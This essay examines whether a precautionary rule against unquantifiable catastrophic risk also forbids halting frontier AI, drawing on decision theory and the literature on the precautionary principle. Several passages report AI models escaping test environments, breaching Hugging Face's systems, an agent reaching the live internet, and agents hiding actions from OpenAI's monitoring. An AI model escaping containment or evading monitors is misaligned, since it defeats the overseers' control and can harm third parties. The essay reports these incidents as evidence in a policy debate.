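# The objection that halting AI development carries unquantifiable catastrophic risks too

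## The rule, the objection and the terms both use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training stronger ones. Many people who do that work, and many who study it from outside, think it could end in catastrophe, at worst in human extinction. Some of them conclude that the work should stop. One argument for stopping rests on a principle, here called "the rule", that an unquantifiable risk of catastrophe is enough to make an act intolerable. Training ever stronger models carries such a risk, so under the rule developers should halt. A halt means that developers stop training models more capable than the best existing ones, while people keep using the models they already have.

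Critics answer with the symmetry objection, which applies the same rule to the halt. Stopping may delay pandemic defences that better AI would help to build. It may also hand the lead to less careful developers, or prolong economic and scientific stagnation. Nobody can put a defensible number on these dangers either, and some of them could be catastrophic. If that is right, the rule forbids both halting and continuing, so it can't help a government choose between them. A critic can raise this objection and still favour a halt on other grounds, for instance because the dangers of continuing look larger.

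Supporters of a halt mostly accept that it has drawbacks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, opening some paths to authoritarian power and giving up the American lead, but they judge a race to superintelligence to be even more dangerous. They are comparing two sets of risks. The rule on its own involves no such comparison, and the dispute is largely about whether it needs one.

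### What makes a risk unquantifiable

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. A roulette player faces risk because the player knows every outcome and its probability. Under uncertainty, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that frontier AI poses a harder problem than Knight's uncertainty, because nobody can complete the list, and analysts need a defined set of events before they can assign probabilities. They contrast it with medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, how doctors detect it and what it costs, so the open question is how often the drug causes it. With an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon, it is unclear what the weapon would be, how an attacker would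 use it and how large the losses would be.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that estimates of loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, also lack relevant historical data. Smaller incidents have begun to supply some. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and breached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, which contained the intrusion (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This incident is evidence that models can escape a test environment, but much weaker evidence about how often an escape would grow into a catastrophe.

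Experts do put numbers on the risk, and Scher and colleagues collect several. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has spoken of a 20 percent probability that things turn out catastrophic, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, of 10 to 25 percent. Both estimates fall toward the low end of the range given by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt. In remarks that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Soares describes experts as split between a 2 to 20 percent chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance above 90 percent. In odds, 2 percent is 1 to 49 and 90 percent is 9 to 1, a difference of a factor of about 440.

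Accounts of the surveys also differ. Law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, writes that a majority of AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or more. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The gap may exist because the questions differed, which is a reason not to average the answers.

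Tokson thinks the case for unquantifiability is overstated. An estimator can break the extinction scenario into parts (someone builds a supremely capable AI, its goals diverge from human interests, it displaces humanity), use precedents to estimate the probability of each part, and multiply the probabilities. Existing AI systems have beaten people in narrow domains and have misbehaved, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. This method makes the estimate easier to inspect but doesn't necessarily make it much narrower. For example, if the evidence allows each of the three probabilities to lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, their product can lie anywhere between 0.001 and 0.73.

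Carpenter and colleagues suggest a different remedy. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters would price them, and the process would be repeated many times. A US government programme on terrorism insurance already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Insurers can therefore estimate losses from an event without precedent, but the estimate may not be trustworthy. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process would not remove the deeper ambiguity.

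A risk is unquantifiable if nobody can defend a probability for it, or even a credible range, with evidence. People may still make many guesses about it, and better evidence can make it quantifiable.

The definition also separates the rule from an argument based on the size of the risk, which people easily confuse with it. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and observe that the nuclear industry takes stringent measures against far smaller dangers. Even someone who accepts only the lowest figure in Soares's range, 2 percent, could argue the same way without the rule. The symmetry objection does not directly apply to this argument, since a critic would have to show that the risks of halting are of similar size.

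### Deciding without a reliable estimate

Industries with long safety records set explicit limits on risk. US aviation standards require that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether AI companies could work with similar limits. They conclude that risk thresholds are the most principled tool but are unreliable for now, because companies cannot yet estimate whether a model stays below the limit.

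Koessler and colleagues advise companies to state how much risk is too much, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as at a step in making a biological weapon, beyond which a company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Developers can test what a model can do with much less uncertainty than they can estimate the harm that will follow. But capability is only a stand-in for risk, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies that ignore the likelihood of harm can set their limits too strictly, since attackers may lack access to the model or defences may improve.

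*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a group of specialists brought together by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommends a similar order of preference: numbers where the evidence supports them, representative scenarios where the error bars grow too large, and capability levels where scenarios fail as well. Numbers suit cyberattacks, because incident reporting is well established and minor harms will probably appear before major ones, but they don't suit loss of control, at least with current tools.

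The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for uncertainty about a model, its assessment and its safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave the margin out. They are also wary of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe to release but cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of.

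None of this advice treats a missing number as settling how large a risk is. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework that NIST, the US standards agency, is now revising, explicitly cautions that failure to measure an AI risk implies neither a high risk nor a low one. It also recommends that development cease safely where catastrophic risks are present, until people can manage them. It does not explain how a developer should establish that such a risk is present when nobody can measure it, and the rule is one answer to that question.

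These tools are also one-sided for judging a halt, because they assess what a model might do and hardly any assess what might happen without it. Caputo and colleagues want decision-makers to consider benefits alongside risks but report that benefits remain difficult to estimate. Tokson, who favours precautionary regulation, notes that regulation could be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it impedes outweigh the uncertain harms.

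### Who has asked for proof of safety

The demand that developers prove safety first is older than the current generation of chatbots. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) placed the burden of proof on AI developers. Where complete proof is out of reach, it invoked the precautionary principle, a family of principles that call for protective action before anyone has proved a serious danger.

The best-known demand came two years later. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. The letter said developers should build powerful systems only once they are "confident that their effects will be positive", and should use the pause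 to write shared protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explain that the pause would not cover all AI research or systems already on the market. A one-sentence statement in May 2023, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, asked for much less. It called reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority, as TIME reported, and mentioned neither proof nor a halt.

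Researchers have since turned the demand for proof into proposals of differing strictness. *Affirmative safety* (2024) draws on high-risk industries in which a manufacturer must show that its activities keep risk below an acceptable level. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an existential risk of 0.001 percent per century as an example of such a level and recommends slow development until the risk is below it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' duties under international law, opposes authorising AI products for the market until people fully understand their potential harms, including any existential threat. As written, only the last proposal resembles the rule, but all three can have the same effect in practice, because a developer who cannot credibly estimate the risk cannot show that it is under any limit.

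Two texts from 2025 tie a halt to such conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI, describes a global halt that might last decades, until robust technical solutions exist. Because the political will to halt is lacking, it mainly calls for the more modest step of preserving the option. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched that autumn, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and the public firmly supports its development. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was not a ban or moratorium in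 the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The prohibition covers only superintelligence, so it is narrower than a halt to all stronger models.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that over a thousand employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control. It asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow development deliberately. The letter is sometimes mistaken for a call to stop, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They want the option of one, and experts whom Nolan consulted say they look to government for it because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. By 4 August the letter had more than 1,300 signatories, according to *Gottheimer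 Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office. In September some company leaders went further and called for an actual slowdown, Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

Soares thought the July letter too mild, and his complaint, which thezvi quotes, comes close to the rule in everyday form. He argued that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, the bridge would close immediately. The comparison is fair about the danger of crossing. But closing a bridge usually means a detour, whose drawbacks are small and familiar, and critics of the rule deny that this is true of a halt to AI.

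### State risk and step risk

Halting AI development would give people more time, which affects some risks differently from others. A state risk accumulates with each year spent in a given situation. For example, the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely it is to be struck by one. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as training a stronger model, and does not depend on how long the transition takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State risks are a reason to develop protection quickly, but step risks give no general reason to hurry or to wait.

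The size of a state risk follows from its hazard, the rate at which the catastrophe strikes per unit of time, provided it has not struck already. Take an illustrative hazard of 0.01 a month. Divide a year into very short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval is 1 minus the hazard times the interval's length, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe within the period is therefore

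1 − e^(−H).

Over twelve months, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability is about 11.3 percent. Adding the monthly figures gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high because it includes the risk from months after the catastrophe has happened. Over two years, H is 0.24 and the probability is about 21 percent.

A step risk does not build up over time in this way. If training a certain model today carries a 5 percent chance of disaster (again an invented figure), a year's delay leaves it at 5 percent unless something changes in the meantime, such as progress in safety research. AI also creates state risks, since criminals can misuse existing models as long as those models stay in use, and a halt to training does not end that. A one-year halt adds only the part of the 11 percent in the example above that stronger AI would have removed during the year, and most of that 11 percent may be there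 with or without stronger AI.

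## Testing whether the rule also forbids a halt

A halt prolongs some dangers. To argue that the rule also forbids a halt, critics need only show that one of these dangers is an unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, not that the dangers are large.

### The objection step by step

The symmetry objection can take this form:

1. An act that carries an unquantifiable risk of catastrophe is intolerable for that reason alone (the rule).
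2. Continuing frontier AI development carries such a risk.
3. Halting it carries such a risk too.
4. So, under the rule, continuing and halting are both intolerable.
5. Governments and developers must do one or the other.
6. A principle that condemns every available act gives no reason to prefer one of them.
7. So the rule gives no reason to halt rather than continue.

Steps 4 and 7 follow from the rest, so anyone who rejects the objection has to deny one of the other five. Many defenders of a halt would deny step 3. They can argue that the halt's dangers are far-fetched, that analysts can estimate them and find them small, or that the dangers already existed and the halt just fails to remove them. Denying step 5 means finding a middle course that carries no unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, such as stopping work on general models while continuing work on narrow AI. Someone who denies step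 6 says that even intolerable acts can be ranked, but ranking them takes a second principle, so the rule alone no longer determines the choice. Others give up step 1, either by dropping the rule or by replacing it with a narrower one. Denying step 2 defeats the objection, but it also defeats the case for a halt under the rule.

### Three acts under the rule

The rule is easiest to apply to continuing AI development. It forbids continuing because expert estimates of the danger differ too widely for anyone to defend one of them with evidence.

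The rule forbids the joint halt, a two-year, verified halt by the United States and China, if it could lead to catastrophe in at least one way whose risk nobody can defensibly quantify. Critics can suggest several. During the two years, a pandemic might arrive that defences designed with stronger AI would have contained. A third country, or a hidden project, might use the time to take the lead with fewer precautions. The system for verifying the halt might stay in place after it is no longer needed and serve an authoritarian government, a danger that Scher and colleagues concede in their own proposal. These risks are all speculative and therefore hard to quantify, so the rule applies to them.

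The solo halt lasts one year and applies only to developers in the United States. Rivals elsewhere keep training, so the danger of losing the lead is more direct than in the joint halt, but a one-year halt delays defences less than a two-year one. Neither difference matters under the rule, which takes no account of the size of a risk. This is awkward even for people who want a halt, since most of them think a verified agreement with China is much safer than stopping alone.

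The rule might not forbid a very short halt. If American developers stopped for three days, someone could probably defend a tiny upper limit on the harm, which would make the risk quantifiable. Nobody has defended such a limit for a halt of a year or two. The rule also forbids half-measures such as slower training, which keeps some of the danger of stronger models and adds some delay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces a formula by the philosopher Martin Peterson that has a similar effect. It rules out every act with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level, so if every act has such a probability, no options remain.

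### Where the objection comes from

The argument predates the debate about AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the demand for "trial without error", under which people may try something only once they know it is safe. He argued that people could then try nothing, and existing hazards would go on doing harm. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, but thought it usually better to learn from errors and recover from them. Because people must survive an error to learn from it, this preference is a stronger objection to a halt meant to prevent fraud or cyberattacks than to one meant to prevent extinction. The point about existing hazards applies to both.

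Søren Holm and John Harris made the argument in *Nature* in 1999. They formulated the precautionary principle as calling for measures that "prevent the possibility of harm" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, even without proof of the cause (quoted in spiked's *Taking the debate to Europe*, 2004). They argued that delaying a new medical practice can itself cause deaths, so the principle forbids its own use. They later called this the paradox of precaution.

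Their formulation is stricter than many official ones. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The objection has little force against such a principle, which rules out one excuse for doing nothing but leaves governments free to reject a halt that would cost too much or fail. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* starts from a similar wording when it argues that international law obliges states to act on the risk of extinction from AI. The final declaration of the 1994 Seas at Risk conference, which the philosopher Steve Clarke (2009) quotes in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, is closer to the rule. It says that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about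 an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it.

Neil Manson gave the argument its clearest form in 2002. According to Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), he found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a damage condition (how bad the possible harm must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence must connect the activity to the harm) and a remedy. When the damage is catastrophic and a bare possibility satisfies the knowledge condition, Manson called the result the catastrophe principle. This principle fails for the same reason as Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. For all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of caution. Likewise, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe, so the principle also counts against taking it. Manson's example was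 a large cut in American carbon emissions, which might lead to a depression, then chaos, then dictatorship. The rule is almost the same as the catastrophe principle, because a bare possibility seldom has a defensible probability.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the objection famous, first in *Risk and Reason* (2002). In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", since it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. It seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, assume nature is benign, feel losses more than missed gains, and forget that a regulation has effects throughout a system. Sunstein (2005) made the same argument in *Laws of Fear*, with examples that included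 global warming, terrorism and genetic engineering.

Alan Randall, as cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that Sunstein attacks a straw man by assuming that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are roughly in balance. Most versions require a severe danger. Case histories of chemicals and other hazards also suggest that governments have more often regulated too late than too early. In many supposed cases of excessive precaution, they had imposed no rule, or only something mild, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. The reply is a fair defence of precaution in general, but it does not answer the objection to this rule. The rule requires a severe danger, but the possible catastrophes of a halt are severe too, and because the rule ignores probability, the objection works whether or not the risks balance. The case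 histories also concern particular products, so they are weak evidence about stopping a technology with many uses.

Clarke applied the argument to AI in 2005, in a paper on proposals to halt research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of possible catastrophes. Clarke found that versions of the principle strong enough to justify such restrictions contradict themselves, and that weaker versions do not justify the restrictions. The 2009 paper then separated two arguments that critics tend to conflate. Manson's argument is about harm that a precaution causes, while Sunstein's is mainly about benefits that it prevents, such as the lives an untested drug would have saved. A halt might cause harm by letting a careless developer take the lead, and it might prevent a benefit by delaying a vaccine. A defender of a halt may have a good answer to only one of these arguments.

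Clarke also suggests that people can use the strong principle for years without noticing the contradiction because they apply it to one proposed act at a time and don't think to apply it to the remedy. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, does apply it to the remedy in a recent essay on AI. It lists benefits that restrictions might prevent, such as faster vaccine development and protein modelling, and concludes that the principle is probably little help in judging AI developers.

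### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

If the trouble comes from judging acts one at a time, a rule that compares them should avoid it. The best-known candidate is maximin, which is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of outcomes, not probabilities, and it never rules out every act.

As a general policy maximin is far too cautious. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6 depending on events and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, giving up 8 in one case to gain 1 in the other. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York who turns down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane there might crash. Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006, building on John Rawls, that people should use maximin only under four conditions:

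- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The acts that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

A decision about AI plausibly meets the first and third conditions, but the condition about gains is harder to meet. Clarke points out that opponents of genetically modified crops argue that the crops will not end hunger, which suggests that they care about ending it. Likewise, few people who want an AI halt think that pandemic defences matter little. The conditions also assume that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, which a halt does not do if extinction remains possible during it. Steel objects more broadly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that when conditions like Gardiner's hold, the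 choice is easy and many rival rules agree on it, so such cases are little guide to hard ones. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and questions whether any single rule or formula can capture precaution.

In an invented example, extinction is possible whether AI development halts or continues. Extinction counts as −100 and the ordinary losses from a halt count as −5, and nobody can assign probabilities to four hypotheses.

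| | Only a halt prevents extinction | No extinction either way | Extinction either way | Only continuing prevents extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | −5 | −5 | −100 | −100 |
| Continue | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

The worst outcome in both rows is −100, so maximin gives no answer. A related rule, minimax regret, compares acts by their regret, which is the gap between an act's result under a hypothesis and the best result available under that hypothesis. The rule selects the act whose largest regret is smallest. Halting has a largest regret of 100, in the last column, and continuing has a largest regret of 95, in the first. Minimax regret therefore selects continuing, but only because halting has ordinary losses.

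If the decision-maker removes the last column as too far-fetched, the largest regret of halting falls to 5 and minimax regret strongly favours a halt. Maximin is still tied, because the table still includes the column where extinction happens either way. Removing that column is hard to justify for the solo halt, since a developer abroad could build the dangerous system while American developers wait. It is easier to justify for the joint halt. If both columns are removed, the worst result of halting is −5 and maximin favours a halt too. The result therefore depends on which hypotheses belong in the table, and neither maximin nor minimax regret settles that.

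### Steel's repair

A knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence of a threat the rule requires, is meant to settle whether the rule also forbids a halt. The philosopher Hopster observes that scholars of precaution, despite their other disputes, seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. But a fixed minimum of evidence is not enough to save the principle. Steel points out that the principle still contradicts itself whenever the precaution's own harmful effects reach the same minimum. Limiting the decision to one danger doesn't help either. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection has no good reason to ignore the resistant bacteria that heavy use of antibiotics can breed.

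Steel's own version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, has three parts. The first is a general requirement that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. The second is a template, close to Manson's three parts: if an activity could cause a specified harm, and the evidence reaches a specified level, a specified precaution should be taken. The third is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

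The decision-maker adapts the principle to a particular case by picking a safety target, defining the harm as missing it, and then picking the least demanding knowledge condition under which the principle does not contradict itself. Steel's main example is climate change. A carbon tax would, on the estimates Steel uses, reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050. Steel finds little basis for calling this an economic catastrophe, so the principle can support the tax without also ruling it out.

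The consistency test can be written as an inequality. Let C be the strength of the evidence that continuing leads to the harm, H the strength of the evidence that halting leads to it, and k the level that the knowledge condition demands. The principle recommends a halt when C is at least k, and recommends against the halt when H is at least k. A halt passes only if

H < k ≤ C.

A suitable k exists only if C is greater than H, meaning the evidence against continuing is stronger. Steel's procedure then sets k just above H. If H is greater than C, the same procedure produces a consistent principle that recommends continuing as the precaution. Real evidence may not fit on a single scale, but the inequality shows that the repaired principle compares the two sides. The original rule's fault is that it in effect sets k so low that both C and H exceed it.

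The test does not quickly settle whether the rule forbids the joint halt, because the arguments for and against halting both combine well-supported steps with speculative ones. The argument for halting includes a speculative step from an incident like the Hugging Face breach to a catastrophe. Pandemics, which the argument against halting cites, have killed millions, but nobody has shown that AI trained in the next two years would stop one. Determining whether C exceeds H requires comparing these gaps risk by risk.

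The solo halt faces an extra difficulty because its main danger is that a less careful developer abroad trains the dangerous model. Much of the evidence for this danger is evidence that frontier AI is dangerous, so a finding that raises C tends to raise H too. A government that fears its own developers has at least as much reason to fear less careful ones abroad. The solo halt passes only if the evidence that it would help those developers, or make their systems more dangerous, is clearly weaker than the evidence against continuing.

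The choice of safety target can decide whether the rule forbids a halt before anyone looks at the evidence, so someone who wants a particular answer about AI can often get it by choosing the target. If the harm is human extinction, a delayed vaccine may not count, because a pandemic can kill a great many people without causing extinction. If the harm is the death of many millions, the delay does count, and the record of past pandemics supports counting it. Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, objects that Steel never says what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy.

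A halt must also be efficient. It is more burdensome than other precautions, such as capability thresholds, so it meets this requirement only if the less burdensome measures would miss the target. Its supporters can argue that they would, for example because nobody can yet verify that the safeguards work. But Turner and Hartzell note that the less anyone understands about how an activity causes harm, the harder it is to know which precaution will be effective, which complicates any such argument. They also warn that a very demanding knowledge condition makes the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for.

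### Ways out

The simplest response is to drop the rule. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson 2007) makes the general case for doing so. Oddly, the rule would also stop applying if researchers established beyond doubt that training the next model carried a 10 percent chance of extinction, because the risk would then be quantifiable. A defender would have to argue from the size of the risk instead, and that argument does not need the rule.

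In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik recommends expected value instead, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Tomasik imagines two pesticides, each with only one preliminary study behind it. One looks very likely to cause cancer and the other shows no sign of it. Assuming the worst about both would mean controlling them equally strictly, which ignores the little evidence there is. Tomasik still favours developing transformative technology slowly, because if it works people can enjoy it for billions of years, while a serious mistake might last just as long. Tomasik also accepts that careful developers can't slow down too far when others might outpace them, and would rather see coordinated controls than a race. By that reasoning the joint halt looks better than the solo halt, whereas the rule gives no basis for preferring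 either.

Expected value, though, requires probabilities that nobody can defend. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real decisions as if they were casino games with known odds. Anyone who uses expected value here should present the probabilities as judgements and check whether changing them changes the answer.

Narrowing the rule or making it comparative preserves more of its purpose. A narrower rule applies only to threats backed by a stated amount of evidence, so it can recommend a halt if the threat from continuing meets that standard and the threat from halting does not. A comparative rule, such as maximin or Steel's, ranks the options together. The original rule's chief attraction was that one fact about an act settled whether to permit it. Both revisions give that up, because the decision-maker has to describe the alternative as carefully as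 the act.

The remaining way to defend the rule is to find a relevant difference between halting AI development and continuing it. One candidate is evidence, which is decisive on Steel's approach. Another is reversibility. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more later, an act that keeps their options open has extra value compared with one they cannot undo. Clearing a rainforest, for example, ends every other use of it. A halt that developers can lift seems to keep options open, but waiting can also close them off. Greenhouse gases build up while governments delay, and a country that stops training AI systems may not recover its lead. A third difference is that causing a danger may be worse than failing to remove one. A defender who relies on any of these differences has amended the rule so that it forbids an act with an unquantifiable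 risk of catastrophe only if some alternative is better in the chosen respect. The defender must then show that a halt is such an alternative.

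## Choosing which halt to judge and what to compare it with

Steel's test compares the evidence against continuing with the evidence against halting, so applying it requires knowing what the halt consists of. Calls for a halt often leave this open. In an August letter, US senator Sanders (2026) asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, as they had earlier promised to do if safety measures fell behind or capabilities reached a critical threshold. But the letter set no length for the pause and no criteria for ending it, and since it went to only three companies, Google could have carried on. Anyone judging such a proposal has to fill in these gaps, and the risks of the halt depend on how they do it.

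### Who stops, and what stops

A halt can cover one company, every developer in one country, or several countries under an agreement. Including more participants leaves fewer rivals free to take the lead, but makes the halt harder to arrange and check. OpenAI has said it will push for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

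Developers can stop training stronger models, stop releasing them or stop using them in their own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, use by the company's own staff and public release as separate stages with different safeguards. A halt at one stage leaves the dangers of the others in place. The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing models, so a ban on releases would not have prevented it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, but withholding a model does not by itself stop a company from training the next one.

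A halt can also cover hardware. Suppose the computing power behind the largest training run would have grown fourfold each year. If factories keep making chips during a two-year halt, the first run afterwards could be sixteen times as large as the last one before it, an increase developers would otherwise have made in several steps. Limiting chip production as well would avoid this jump, but it would hold back computing for other purposes and be slower to undo, since a chip factory takes years to build.

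Exemptions matter most for safety research. Delay alone does not reduce a step risk, so a halt that also stops safety research could defeat much of its purpose. But some of this research needs very capable models, and a generous exemption might let developers carry on much as before by calling their work safety research.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in the late summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that it classes as critical. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks.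 Smaller runs continued so that researchers could observe the models and test the safeguards, and OpenAI moved safety work into its new, more secure systems first. The added monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an AI agent in training reached the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Before restarting, it required confirmation that it had closed the gap and further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. Condon dates the wider decision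 to 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted only about six days.

The table compares these pauses with the two invented examples. Both examples stop training but don't restrict chip production, and both end on a fixed date unless governments renew them.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Joint halt | Solo halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops | One company | One company | The United States and China | Developers in the United States |
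| What stops | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Training of models stronger than the best existing ones | The same |
| What continues | Smaller runs and safety work | Work on less capable models | Use of existing models, narrow AI, safety research on existing models | The same |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | About six to eleven days | Two years | One year |
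| Condition for restarting | OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient | OpenAI closes the gap and tests further | The end date, unless both governments renew | The end date, unless the government renews |

The September pause is evidence that a short halt can produce useful information. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and Reuters reports that they found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it restarted. The pauses are much weaker evidence about a halt of a year or two. Rivals had little time to gain from them, though at least one did not stop. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, expected the August pause to delay later releases but not the next one, according to Liu (2026) in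 Yicai's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*.

Both pauses also ended, or were to end, when OpenAI itself was satisfied. Liu quotes online commenters who asked what evidence outsiders would see that the company had met its own standard, and others who suspected that a safety pause could be an excuse for a training run that was going badly. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. Reuters reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The lack of outside verification would matter much more in the joint halt, where governments rather than one company would have to trust the restart.

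OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, goes further, proposing that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Stopping would then be the default, and the developer would have to justify each run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, so the proposal does not yet specify how strong the documentation must be.

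The restart condition often determines how long a halt lasts, and therefore which risks it carries. A halt that ends on a set date can be too short to achieve anything. A halt that lasts until scientists agree that stronger AI is safe might last decades, which MIRI's proposal allows for. The rule best fits a halt that lasts until someone can defend an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which might never happen. Critics who measure the dangers of an endless halt are not describing the solo halt, and supporters can't defend an endless halt by citing the minor downsides of a one-year one.

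### Three baselines

The second choice is the baseline, since a halt adds or removes risk only in comparison with something. One baseline is today's world, frozen with its present models and dangers. Another is the continuation of today's trends, in which companies train stronger models and people use them in both helpful and harmful ways. A third is what rivals would do regardless of what the actor in question decides.

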